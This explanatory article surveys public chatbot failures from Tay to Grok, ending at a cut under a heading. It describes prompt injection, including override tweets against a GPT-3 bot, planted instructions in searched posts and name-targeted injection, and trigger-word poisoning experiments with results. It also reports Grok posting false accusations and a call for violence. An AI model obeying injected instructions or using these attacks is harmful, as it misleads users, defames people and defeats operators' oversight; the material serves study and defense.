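# Failures of chatbots that post on public social media without review

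## How a chatbot comes to post in public

A posting chatbot writes and publishes messages from its own social media account, with no person approving each one. Most chatbots reply privately to the person who asked, but a posting chatbot's replies are public and appear under a name that readers connect with the company behind it. Microsoft launched one called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. The best documented is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies on X (formerly Twitter) to users who tag its account, @grok. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) counted more than 7.1 million posts asking it for a reply in the last seven days of August 2025 alone. The account was still active in November 2026, when *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a reply critical of its owner.

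Some of these accounts have published racist abuse, false accusations and sexualised pictures of real people. Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that in November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, over such pictures.

In some of these failures, users taught the chatbot to be abusive. In others, the chatbot repeated a sentence someone had just given it, and the program itself did not change. People often describe both as teaching, but telling them apart requires some understanding of what happens between a user's question and the published answer.

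### From a mention to a published reply

A user who sees a post claiming that a town has banned bicycles might reply, "@grok is this true?" Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies inside existing threads. The median request came about five hours after the thread began. Grok answered only about 62% of the requests that Mei and colleagues counted later in 2025. X sets tighter limits for users who do not pay, and at the time had not disclosed what the limits were.

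When a request goes through, software first assembles the context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes a single reply. The context contains the user's question, the posts above it in the thread, and sometimes profile details or search results. According to X's help pages, Grok can search public posts and the web before answering, and the program determines for each question whether to do so.

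The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, which the software places before every conversation. xAI publishes the prompts for @grok on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the company now uses the name SpaceXAI. The prompts are mostly ordinary English sentences, and small edits to them matter a great deal. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a warning from Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

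A large language model then writes the reply. The model is a neural network, in effect a vast set of adjustable numbers, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It calculates which word or fragment of a word is likely to follow the context, adds one, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The numbers stay fixed during this process, so anything specific to one reply comes from the context or from chance in the choice of words. The operator's instructions, a stranger's joke and a web page all arrive as text in that same context. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, which makes a model more likely to follow them but does not guarantee that it will. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* that such models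 do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

A filter may check the draft, typically a toxicity classifier, which is a program that scores text for abuse, insults or obscenity. The operator can hold back anything above a chosen score. Outsiders seldom know which checks an operator runs. After Grok posted antisemitic abuse in July 2025, its account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

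The chatbot then posts its reply, a median of 2.68 minutes after the request in Bobek and colleagues' data. Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 13,000 replies per hour. At ten seconds each, reading them all before publication would require about 36 people on duty around the clock. That is a large staff, though a company of xAI's size could conceivably employ it, and the review would slow the replies.

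Once the post is up, people can answer it, copy it or report it. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, directs users to X's ordinary reporting tools for harmful Grok posts. Half of the chatbot replies that Mei's team tracked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. But each reply becomes part of the thread, and the software may include it in the context it gives the model when another user tags the account, so one bad answer can help produce another.

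### Four ways users' words shape the output

Suppose somebody wants a posting chatbot to insult the people of Quillham, an invented town, with the sentence "Quillham people have soup for brains."

The easiest way to get a chatbot to post a particular sentence is to ask. The user writes "repeat after me", followed by the sentence, and the chatbot posts it. This doesn't change the model, so another user who asks about Quillham a minute later gets an ordinary answer about the town. Tay had a repeat function of this kind, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020).

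A similar trick worked on Grok ten years later. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes how Grok's account published a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination in August 2026. Three days before that article, IBTimes UK had traced the posts to users who apparently got the chatbot to repeat text from their profiles. Grok's replies attributed the episode to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from a user or a web page as an instruction. That may be right, but a language model's explanation of its own output is also generated text, not the result of an investigation.

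A chatbot can also post an insult that nobody asked for. Suppose three people in a thread about a bus strike in Quillham have written that the town has soup for brains, and a fourth tags the chatbot to ask when the buses will run. Because the insult is in the chatbot's context, similar words become more likely in its reply, and it may post "Not before Monday, soup-brains", a sentence that no user wrote. The effect does not carry over to a different thread. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok, describes one form of this as tone mirroring, in which the model takes on the slang and hostility of the posts it is answering.

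The operator's instructions can strengthen the effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the @grok account blamed its July 2025 posts partly on an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to the statement, this reinforced hate speech already present in a thread. Search results can have a similar effect. In another statement Willison quotes, xAI explained that when users asked its Grok 4 model for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet and picked up "MechaHitler" from a viral meme about Grok's earlier posts.

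Retraining takes longer. The operator stores the chatbot's conversations, including the insult about soup, and some weeks later uses them for fine-tuning, which adjusts the numbers inside an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Somebody who never saw the bus strike thread then asks what Quillham is like in a new thread, and the chatbot's answer mentions soup. Deleting the old posts no longer helps, so the operator has to return to an earlier copy of the model or train it again to remove the insult.

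Dialogue-based learning means retraining a chatbot on the conversations it has had since release. If users plant insults in those conversations to spoil the training, they are carrying out data poisoning. X states that it may share users' exchanges with Grok, as well as their public posts and profiles, with xAI for training and fine-tuning. Users can refuse, but Engadget's *Here's how to stop Grok's AI models using your tweets for training* pointed out that X had opted everyone in by default. Users could therefore influence Grok's training, but this doesn't show that any particular bad post resulted from it. Whether Tay learned this way is also less certain than its reputation suggests. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay retrained on every new conversation, but they take this from an earlier paper, not from Microsoft's records.

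The model may also have learned the insult before any user talked to the chatbot. If people on the platform have joked about Quillham's soup for ten years, and the developer includes their posts in the text from which the model first learns language, the model will already have the association when it is released. A running joke has more effect than a single joke, which has little among billions of sentences. Filtering the text beforehand is a better option than training the model against the insult later or telling it in the system prompt to avoid it.

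Mahadevan told Czopek that Grok was trained partly on X posts. In June 2025, Musk asked X users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for use in Grok's training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke exposure is not real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

Only the original training and retraining change the model. A rough test is therefore to ask the same question from another account, in an empty thread. If the reply no longer mentions soup, the earlier mention probably came from a command or from the surrounding posts. If it still does, the cause may be the model, a live search that found the old joke, or the system prompt, which applies in every thread.

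A chatbot's posts depend on its system prompt as well as its training. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about baseball, animals and taxes. A badly retrained model might behave in roughly the same way, but xAI attributed the replies to an unauthorised edit of the system prompt. An operator can reverse such an edit in minutes without retraining the model.

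### How public posting differs from private chat

Grok also answers in a private chat window, where a user can type the same words as in a public post. But on social platforms users manage a visible identity in front of an audience, as Migliarini and colleagues point out, and this gives them reasons to perform that they lack in a private chat. Mei and colleagues found users seeking support for their side of an argument in 18.9% of the interactions they classified, and debating with Grok itself in 13.5%. Some users called on Grok as a news programme calls on a guest expert.

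Public threads also involve strangers. In a private chat, the user normally supplies most of the conversation, so a user who receives abuse has often prompted it. In public, one person can write the provocation, a second can tag the chatbot, and a third can be the target. One Grok post in July 2025 purported to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. According to Michigan Public, the account appeared to have no connection with the woman.

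Users have more reason to provoke a chatbot that posts in public than a private one, because if it swears they get a post with a company's name on it that others can share, rather than just an anecdote. When Grok's antisemitic posts began to draw attention that July, Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right platform Gab, wrote, "Incredible things are happening." A user replying to Torba's post asked the question that led Grok to praise Hitler.

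Such successes are rare relative to all traffic. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of requests as harassment. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies in the @GrokSet data, or 0.09%, and most of those were obscene or casually rude. At 13,000 replies an hour, that rate would yield about a dozen an hour. The figure is a lower bound, because X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. The @GrokSet data run from March to early October 2025, but the classifier marked no reply in them as an attack on a group's identity. Journalists have copies of posts from 8 July that plainly qualify, so deletion, sampling or classifier errors must explain that result.

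Czopek quotes the July posts largely from screenshots that users took before the originals disappeared. An operator can delete a post but cannot take back the screenshots of it, which often leave out the thread. Without the thread, a reader cannot tell whether a user dictated the sentence, the chatbot took it from earlier posts, or the chatbot produced it unprompted.

### Chronology, 2014 to 2026

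Companies ran into the copying problem in 2014 and 2015, when their accounts used simple automation rather than language models. Grok's first listed failure, in February 2025, came shortly before it began replying in public. An xAI cofounder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The sexualised images date from around the start of 2026, according to *grok*, Masnick and Bode's running coverage on the blog Techdirt.

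| Date | Operator | Platform | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | New England Patriots, an American football team | Twitter | An automated promotion copied a follower's racist username onto a picture of a team shirt |
| February 2015 | Coca-Cola | Twitter | A campaign bot turned lines from *Mein Kampf* into cheerful pictures made of text |
| March 2016 | Microsoft (Tay) | Twitter | Racist and antisemitic posts, some of them copied on command |
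| December 2020 to January 2021 | Scatter Lab (Lee Luda) | Facebook Messenger, in private chats | Abusive remarks about minorities, after training on real people's messages |
| 2022 | Yannic Kilcher (GPT-4chan) | 4chan | Abusive posts from a model fine-tuned on the forum's own text |
| February 2025 | xAI (Grok) | X | A prompt change told the model to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation |
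| May 2025 | xAI (Grok) | X | "White genocide" claims in unrelated threads, after a prompt change |
| July 2025 | xAI (Grok) | X | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler, after a prompt change |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | xAI (Grok) | X | Sexualised images of real people, children among them |
| January 2026 | Matt Schlicht (Moltbook) | Moltbook, a forum for AI agents | An exposed database let outsiders take over agents' accounts |
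| August 2026 | xAI (Grok) | X | A false accusation and a call for violence, copied from users' profiles |

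## Bots that repeat what users tell them to say

In 2014 and 2015, two American brand accounts published offensive text that they had copied from users. The source of the text is clear because the accounts filled in templates and could not learn. People still disagree about the source of the offensive text that Microsoft's Tay posted in 2016.

### Brand accounts that published their followers' text

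In November 2014 the New England Patriots became the first National Football League team to reach a million Twitter followers, and asked fans to retweet a message about it. ABC7 Chicago's *New England Patriots apologize for offensive tweet* (2014) explains that an automated system then tweeted a picture of a team jersey with the Twitter handle of each fan who did. The team sent thousands of these tweets in one evening, according to AP. One fan had a racist handle, and the system put it on a jersey like any other and posted the picture from the team's official account.

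The team had apparently foreseen the risk, because its apology mentioned a "filtering system" that had failed, though it did not explain how. A filter that compares words with a list can miss offensive handles, since people write handles without spaces and can replace letters with digits. AP reported that the team deleted the tweet quickly, but MarTech's *Patriots' #1MillionPatriots Twitter Celebration Interrupted By A Racist Troll* reported that it stayed up for more than an hour and drew many retweets.

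Coca-Cola ran into trouble in February 2015, during a campaign against online negativity. In a Super Bowl advertisement, the company asked people to reply to unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. A program then turned each tweet's text into a picture made of typed characters, such as a mouse or a palm tree in sunglasses, and Coca-Cola's account posted it.

The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) reported that the online publication Gawker noticed a white nationalist slogan among these pictures, in the shape of a dog. The slogan came from a Gawker writer's own account, as The New Daily (2015) reported, and ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content* quotes Gawker's editor, Max Read, admitting that Gawker had requested it. Gawker's Adam Pash then wrote a bot that tweeted Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line and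 tagged each line for Coca-Cola's program. For a couple of hours on a Tuesday morning, the company's account published parts of the book as smiling bananas and cats playing drums. Coca-Cola had suspended the campaign by the next day.

One of the lines, arranged in the shape of a pirate ship, was Hitler's description in *Mein Kampf* of his father as a conscientious civil servant. A list of banned words would not have stopped it, because the line contains no word that such a list would include. It is objectionable only to someone who recognises the source.

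### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) describes it as a joint project of Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit. Its stated purpose was to study how people converse. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the slang of a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material that comedians wrote for it.

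Microsoft promised in its launch publicity that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but what that meant in practice is less clear. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. If a chatbot did that by keeping separate notes on each user, it would repeat a troll's abuse only to that troll. Users could spoil Tay for everybody only if their words reached something that all its conversations shared.

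Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, described the preparations in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after the launch. The team had built in "a lot of filtering", carried out user studies with a range of groups, and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. Lee wrote that the stress tests were specifically meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, and that the team had also prepared for many kinds of abuse. The post gives no details of the stress tests or the preparations for abuse, so readers cannot tell how much of the testing involved people trying hard to make Tay misbehave.

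Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets, according to IEEE Spectrum, or more than 96,000, according to the technology site The Verge, before Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. That is about 100 tweets a minute, somewhat less than half Grok's reply rate in August 2025.

IEEE Spectrum calls the abusive share of these tweets "troubling" but gives no figure. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) mentions a denial of the Holocaust and sexist abuse of Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had already endured a long online harassment campaign. Another tweet blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks, compared the sitting president unfavourably with Hitler in racist terms, and praised Donald Trump. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets, but screenshots continued to circulate.

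The company's explanation changed over the next two days. On Thursday it told Business Insider that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson also said that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In Friday's apology, Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that the team had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". BBC's *Tay* pointed out that Lee did not say what the vulnerability was.

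Lee also wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious use. But Microsoft accidentally put the account back online before then, on 30 March, while testing the chatbot. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then sent the same message over and over until the company took the account down.

### The dispute over what went wrong

Many people concluded that Tay had learned to talk like trolls from its conversations with them. Others pointed to a command that made Tay post whatever a user typed. Each explanation could be true of different tweets.

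Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed Tay's launch day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board, where many users enjoy provoking outsiders, began at 11:00. For hours the board's users sent Tay abuse more or less at random. Some of the replies amused them, but Thomas saw no sign that they understood how Tay worked or had changed it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the undocumented command "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with an example to show that it worked.

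The user gave the command, Tay agreed, the user sent the sentence to repeat, and Tay posted it. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security writer Davi Ottenheimer says the user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have come up with the sentence itself. Ottenheimer looked through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and concluded that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictation. The Verge also searched the tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

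Thomas's timeline is good evidence against the idea that ordinary abuse corrupted Tay. Nearly six hours passed between the first thread and the discovery of the command. At its average rate, Tay would have sent about 35,000 tweets in that time, while a determined group tried to make it misbehave. A chatbot that learned quickly from what people told it should have become noticeably worse by then.

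But Tay may have learned from what users told it to repeat. According to the entry "Tay Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and users filled that data with racist language through the repeat command. The entry says Tay then began producing such language in conversations with people who had not provoked it.

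If that is right, the abuse would still have started only after 16:50, so we can't tell from the timing whether Tay was copying or learning. A useful test is to check whether Tay later repeated dictated phrases to other people who hadn't used the command. Thomas at first wrote that Tay could reuse and remix the dictated text, but then looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. As far as Thomas could see, Tay repeated the text once, right after the command, and it spread because the trolls shared it.

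A sentence that Tay posted once and then discarded is not data poisoning as MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines it, because the tampering must leave a weakness in the model that shows up later. Textbooks tend to skip over this distinction. For example, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* uses Tay to introduce the subject and tells students that malicious users manipulated its learning process.

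Microsoft's involvement gives MITRE's entry some credibility. Microsoft helped create the catalogue, under an earlier name, and said at the time that it and MITRE had vetted the attacks in it. Its staff were in a position to know how Tay worked. But the entry's four references are two public incident databases, Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article. The apology mentions neither training data nor the repeat command. IEEE Spectrum claims that Tay absorbed the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, but its evidence is a single exchange.

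In that exchange, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". According to The Guardian, the reply came in the middle of a long and fairly banal conversation. Thomas found a cached copy of the thread and confirmed that nobody had used the repeat command just before the reply.

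So Tay could produce something offensive without being told to repeat it, but that doesn't mean trolls had taught it to. People had been arguing online for years about whether Hitler was an atheist, and Microsoft had trained Tay on public data, so Tay may well have picked up the association before the launch. Thomas thought the reply looked like a standard sentence pattern with badly chosen names in it, and suggested that a question about whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced a similar sentence about Jesus. That is a guess, but it explains the odd wording better than the idea that 4chan users taught Tay the reply, since someone trying to teach Tay to praise Hitler probably wouldn't have started by calling him the inventor of atheism.

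Other examples are weaker still. Business Insider reported that users had dictated some of the offensive tweets but not all. Thomas objected that the pictures in its article appeared to come from trolls' social media posts, so no one could check what had come before the tweets. The Verge thought some of Tay's stranger remarks were unprompted, but it called these "weirder" and the copied ones "nastiest."

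Nobody outside Microsoft knows why the command existed. Thomas suspected a scripted rule left over from early development, when only engineers talked to Tay and wanted a quick way to feed it text. In a later post, Thomas argued that Tay used ALICE, an open-source library of chatbot rules, or something like it, because such libraries include a rule for "repeat after me". Any programmer could write the same rule in a few minutes, so the resemblance is not the scientific proof that Ottenheimer called it. Ingram suggested instead that Microsoft deliberately made Tay repeat people to keep conversations going, as older chatbots did. The spokesperson's phrase "commenting skills" fits a deliberate feature, while Lee's "critical oversight" could refer to either a forgotten rule or a poorly tested feature.

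Lee's wording seems to favour copying in one respect. Lee wrote that the team was working to fix a specific vulnerability, and a stray command fits that description better than learning from conversation does. Learning was the point of the project, and engineers could not have patched it without turning Tay into something else. Yet Lee also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which suggests that Microsoft believed users' behaviour had some wider effect.

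Tay may also have done something between copying and retraining. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft, described it as essentially a search engine. Nobody has confirmed this. But if Tay chose its replies from a store of sentences, Microsoft could have let it add users' sentences to the store as they arrived. One person's insult could then have reached another person an hour later without any change to the underlying program, which would have looked just like learning to someone reading the tweets.

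A chatbot can pick up abuse from its users. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after it went live. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic person. Researchers have since produced the same kind of effect deliberately by poisoning training data. The public has never had access to Tay's logs. Microsoft's timestamped records of the conversations would show whether anyone had dictated a phrase about Hitler and atheism before the question about Gervais. A copy of Tay saved before the launch would be even more useful, because someone could ask it the same question. The code would show whether Tay stored users' sentences, and for whom.

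Thomas acknowledged having no access to the code or test results, and possibly being wrong. On the available evidence, users dictated most of the worst tweets, and there is no good example of Tay reusing a dictated phrase later. The claim that Tay retrained on every conversation, which Rivas and colleagues repeat, may still be true, but it isn't needed to explain what people saw.

### Why XiaoIce had a different record

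Tay was Microsoft's second chatbot of this kind. The company had released XiaoIce in China in 2014, and Lee wrote in the apology that some 40 million people were using it. Two days earlier, Fortune had reported 15 million users on the social network Weibo, so the two figures may measure different things. According to Lee, XiaoIce's success made Microsoft wonder whether a similar chatbot would do as well "in a radically different cultural environment".

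After Tay's failure, the contrast with the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce made Chinese users seem kinder. The BBC suggested that Western audiences react differently to a chatbot they can influence, and compared the temptation to corrupt Tay with the temptation to teach a Furby, a talking toy, to swear. An article from Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. Many turned to it after losing a job or a partner, and often told it they loved it.

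This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only one user in 100,000 had wanted to make XiaoIce say something vile, that would still have been 400 people. Tay's troubles began when one person found the command and another posted it on a forum. With so many users over nearly two years, somebody in China must have tried something similar. Either XiaoIce had no such command, its filters caught the results, or the results never became news.

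The way people used the two chatbots probably made a difference. Someone who privately tells a chatbot about a broken heart has no audience, while most of Tay's users had one. XiaoIce was also on Weibo, where posts are public, so this difference is one of degree. Chinese platforms also remove a good deal of political and abusive material, so a provocative exchange with XiaoIce might have disappeared before many people saw it, and English-language reporters would have been unlikely to notice.

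In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from the messaging service QQ after users circulated unpatriotic answers it had given. Which answers are embarrassing depends on the country, and people in China evidently looked for them.

The two chatbots differed in language, platform, users, filters and the age of their software. Testing the cultural explanation fairly would require releasing the same program, with the same commands, in both places. Microsoft had some reason to favor that explanation, because it attributed the failure to unexpected behavior by Americans when the cause may have been a mistake in the software. If Tay had gone online in China with a working repeat command, someone there would probably have found the command too.

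### The same weakness in language models

A large language model can usually repeat a sentence when a user asks it to, even if nobody at the company wrote a rule for this, because its developer trained it to carry out requests written in ordinary language. The developer therefore can't remove this ability by deleting a command, as they could with a bot that has a built-in repeat command.

In September 2022, Twitter users discovered that they could override the instructions of a bot run by remoteli.io, a website listing remote jobs. The bot was built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and was instructed to respond positively to tweets about remote work. The software placed each incoming tweet after those instructions. If a tweet told the bot to disregard them and do something else, it often did. Users got it to accept responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and to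 reveal its instructions. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot soon went offline. Simon Willison had named this kind of attack "prompt injection" only days before.

The name comes from an older problem with databases. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a command for its database. A malicious visitor can type a piece of a command in place of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

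Language models do not strictly separate the operator's instructions from everybody else's words, because both share one context. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model on many examples to ignore instructions in the wrong part. This helps a good deal, but text that closely resembles an instruction can still affect the output as an instruction would.

Specifying exactly what the model should ignore would also be difficult. Suppose someone posts "Name one good thing about Quillham", and a user tags the chatbot underneath with the words "Go on, then". The user wants the chatbot to follow the instruction in the post, so a chatbot that ignored every instruction in other people's posts would be useless here. If someone instead posts a request for an insult about Quillham, and a user tags the chatbot to ask whether the author is joking, the chatbot should discuss the request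 rather than follow it. The two posts are almost identical in form, so the model has to infer what the user wants from the few words in the tag.

Operators therefore add filters that look for suspicious instructions and block them. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, an August 2026 news story, compares this to putting a safety rail around a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. A filter has to recognise an instruction in any wording or language, because an attacker needs only one version that gets through. As the title suggests, attackers can also encrypt their instructions to disguise them.

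In the remoteli.io case, the person talking to the bot wrote the malicious text. A chatbot that searches for information can also pick up malicious text from someone outside the conversation, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Willison's *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* describes a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who posted a tweet containing an instruction and an invented word. When someone used that word in a question to Grok, Grok's search added the tweet to the model's context, and the model followed the instruction and wrote a harmless poem. But anyone can post on X, and Grok apparently searched it for every response, so Willison called X one of the most hostile environments imaginable for this kind of attack.

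In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's system prompt began with the name, handle and location of the user who was asking. Willison explained in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that this let an attacker plant an instruction, in a post or elsewhere, that took effect only for one named person or for users in one country. Anyone else who tested the same text would see Grok behave normally. After Rehberger spent several weeks answering xAI's questions about this and other weaknesses, the company closed all the reports as "Informational", a label that normally means no fix is planned.

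Users of X write their own display names, so putting the name in the system prompt placed a user's words among the operator's instructions. Developers train models to trust that part of the context most.

In August 2026, Grok's posts included text from profiles, including a false accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) dates the incident to a Tuesday, which was 11 August. The accusation appeared under the name of a product made by Musk's own company, and people shared it widely.

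IBTimes UK quoted Grok's explanation that this was a "prompt-injection glitch", but xAI has not published the details needed to tell whether that description is right. If a profile contained a hidden instruction and the model followed it while answering an unrelated question, this was prompt injection in the strict sense. If a user openly asked Grok to read out a profile, the model correctly treated the user as the source of its instructions. It did what the user asked, as Tay had done, and its mistake was to post the words publicly without making clear whose they were. The reports suggest that open requests played at least some part.

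The two possibilities call for different fixes. xAI could counter hidden instructions by further training the model to read profiles without obeying them, or by leaving profiles out of the context. Neither would help much against an open request, because a user can type the insult into the question instead. For open requests, the operator has to decide what its account will repeat for a stranger and enforce that decision on the finished reply. The Patriots faced the same decision in 2014, when their system copied a handle from a user's profile onto a jersey.

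## Retraining a chatbot on what users say

Unlike copying, dialogue-based learning changes the chatbot itself. An operator releases a chatbot, stores its conversations, fine-tunes the model on some of them and releases the new version. Conversations with that version are then stored for the next round of fine-tuning.

For the fine-tuning step, the operator cuts each conversation into pairs. Each pair consists of a context, usually the last few messages, and the reply that followed. Training adjusts the model's numbers to make that reply more probable in that context. If the reply consists of the words r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training increases the sum

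log P(r₁ | context) + log P(r₂ | context, r₁) + log P(r₃ | context, r₁, r₂) + …

where P is the probability that the model gives each word after reading everything before it.

The operator also has to decide whose messages count as replies for the chatbot to imitate. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the loop in which only users' messages count as replies, because a chatbot trained on its own messages would reinforce its own mistakes. The chatbot therefore learns to write like its users. If it says that rain is likely and a user answers with an insult, the next version learns from that pair to answer weather reports with insults.

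### What poisoned conversations did to two chatbots

The Virginia Tech team wanted to know how much abuse users would have to plant to spoil a chatbot. Experiments on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so the team used other chatbots in place of users. The team tested BART, a small language model that it had fine-tuned on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. It also tested an early version of BlenderBot, which Facebook's researchers had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality. The team generated 24,000 ten-message conversations for both models.

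An automated troll then joined some of the conversations and insulted the chatbot. Weeks and colleagues defined the injection rate as the percentage of training conversations that contained at least one toxic message. After retraining, they sent each chatbot 1,000 clean messages and 1,000 toxic ones, and used a toxicity classifier to label the replies. The response toxicity rate is the percentage of test messages that got a toxic reply. The table shows averages over five runs in which the troll was a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments.

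| Injection rate | BART, clean messages | BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, clean messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |

At an injection rate of 1%, BART gave a toxic reply to about one clean message in 800, so an operator who tested the new version with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. But it gave toxic replies to almost one in ten toxic messages, about fifteen times the rate without poisoning. Somebody on a public platform will soon swear at a new chatbot, so users would find the problem quickly even if the operator had missed it.

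Between the last two rows, the poison injection rate tripled, while BART's toxic replies to clean messages rose more than sixfold. The true figures for toxic replies were probably higher, because the team had tuned its classifier to avoid false alarms and it caught only 65.9% of toxic text in testing.

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot held up better because its training conversations were carefully chosen. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in size and in the chatbots that simulated their users. BlenderBot talked to a copy of itself, so the clean part of its new training data closely resembled its own output, which may have limited how much it changed.

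The insults also had more effect when they fit the conversation. At the 30% injection rate, BART gave toxic replies to 21.98% of clean messages when the troll was a chatbot, but to only 1.52% when the troll posted abusive tweets picked at random. A model can learn little about when to use a reply that is unrelated to what came before. Human trolls who respond to what the chatbot says might therefore do more harm than a program that posts unrelated slurs.

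The team also tried a less conspicuous attack. The troll wrote a harmless message containing a chosen trigger word, let the chatbot answer, and then wrote an insult. After retraining, the model associated the word with abuse. At an injection rate of 10%, BART gave toxic replies to 74.82% of clean messages that contained the word and to 1.30% of those that didn't. An operator can't easily test for a word it doesn't know. On a public platform, the attacker could later use the word in a stranger's thread to make the chatbot abuse everyone there.

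BlenderBot mostly resisted this attack when the insults varied, with a rate of 2.18% even at 30% injection. With more repetitive insults, the rate reached 99.5%. But repetition makes the attack easier to catch, because an operator can search the stored conversations for recurring phrases.

### How much a few persistent users can contribute

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users between rounds of retraining. Twenty are trolls who send 20 messages each, and the other 980 send one message each. The trolls are 2% of the users but write 400 of the 1,380 messages, or 29% of the data.

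That is close to the bottom row of the table, but this chatbot wouldn't necessarily insult one polite user in five. The comparison is reasonable if every message begins its own conversation, because 29% of the conversations are then poisoned. If each troll instead has one long conversation, only 2% of the conversations are poisoned, although the trolls have written just as much. All the conversations in the experiment had the same length, so its results can't show which percentage matters more. The experiment also used 60,000 pairs in each round of training, and 1,380 messages would probably change a model much less.

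The experiment also did not include individual users. Its troll was a program that could enter any conversation, and nobody could ban it or limit how much it wrote. A real operator can ban users and limit how much each one contributes. If the operator in the example uses at most five messages from each person, the trolls' share falls to 100 messages in 1,080, or about 9%. With one message each, it falls to 2%. The trolls can get around this by opening 400 accounts and sending one message from each, so the limit only helps if accounts are difficult to create in bulk.

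### Cleaning the data before training

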